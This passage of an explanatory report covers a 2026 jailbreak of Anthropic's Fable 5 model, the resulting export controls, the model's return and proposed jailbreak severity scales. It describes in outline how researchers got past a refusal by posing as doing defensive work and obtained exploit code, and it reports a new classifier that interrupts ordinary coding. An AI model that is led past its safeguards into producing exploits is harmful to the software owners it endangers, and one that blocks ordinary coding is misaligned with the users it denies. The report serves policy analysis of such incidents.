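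Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Anthropic's models. The government had approved 111 organisations to receive the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. From this point of view, the jailbreak was one more reason to doubt that Anthropic could keep dangerous abilities away from foreign governments.

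Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In a fuller account on June 30, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, but that every model it tried could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. On this account, an attacker gained nothing from the jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

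The two sides also disagree about what was said by phone. Fortune (2026) reported that White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix or withdraw the model. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that officials had demanded it take the model down without giving it any details.

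The technical disagreement is easier to resolve than the question of who was rude to whom, which public evidence can't settle. Anyone with Amazon's report could give the same tasks to weaker models and see whether they succeed. Anthropic's account is better supported because it did this and named the models, while the officials published no evidence for their claim about the full abilities of Mythos.

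### What outside experts said

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* is by Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic had shown her the report privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She wrote that the researchers got past a refusal by asking for ordinary defensive work, and that turning the results into working tests took several manual steps. She argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software, and that foreign and open-weight models would soon offer the same help.

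More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter shows how much defenders valued the models, but it's weaker evidence about the jailbreak because most of the signatories hadn't seen the report. Moussouris had read it, but Anthropic had chosen her to do so.

Lawyers had separate doubts about the letter's legal basis. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Export rules usually cover goods and software that leave the country, but customers use Fable 5 remotely, on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned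 whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The critics make a strong case that the government overreacted to this finding. They offer less guidance to an official who hears that a model with exceptional hacking skills may have lost its safeguards and can't yet confirm it. Waiting two weeks for a full comparison could be dangerous. But a 90-minute deadline was too short for even a rough comparison. Testing two or three older models for a few hours might have shown that they could do the same work.

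### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day with the new classifier. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

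According to Anthropic, government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that's right, the original version was not much of an emergency. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and the new classifier does interrupt ordinary coding more often. After the return, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that leave software flaws for someone else to find.

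The case could also change what testers are willing to report. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about having "snitched" on Anthropic. A researcher who has seen a narrow finding lead to a model's worldwide shutdown might not tell the government about the next one, while a competitor might be too eager to report problems in a rival's model.

### What a severity scale would have changed

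In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak gets a level from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
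- how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0. Otherwise the scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a repair will take a long time, for example.

Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have rated as serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

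The Amazon finding would be level 0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things. If the officials are right, its first two scores would be high. Both sides would have known from the scale what to test first, though not which account was correct. Amazon could have included the comparison with weaker models in its report, and Jassy could have given Bessent a provisional level along with the news.

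Even with a score, the government still wouldn't have known what to do. Anthropic says it would start on temporary protections as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak was among the most severe, but the draft sets no level at which officials should restrict a model. A score also wouldn't have repaired the distrust over the list of organisations with access to Mythos. And a company that grades jailbreaks of its own products has an interest in low grades, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals and developers to publish how often they overrule the experts.

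The scale that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026 has the advantage of coming from a group of competing developers. Ferreira compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* observes that AI companies have come to a conclusion that software security teams reached years ago. Those teams also learned that a high score describes how bad a flaw could be, and that many high-scoring flaws never lead to an attack. A government that shut down models based on the score alone could repeat the mistake of June.

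On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, the think tank CNAS (2026) proposed a process for the government to handle new jailbreaks. One office would receive reports, assess the severity of each jailbreak and set the response accordingly. Jassy could have sent Amazon's report to such an office instead of to the Treasury Secretary. The National Security Agency and the government's AI testing centre would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were gaining.
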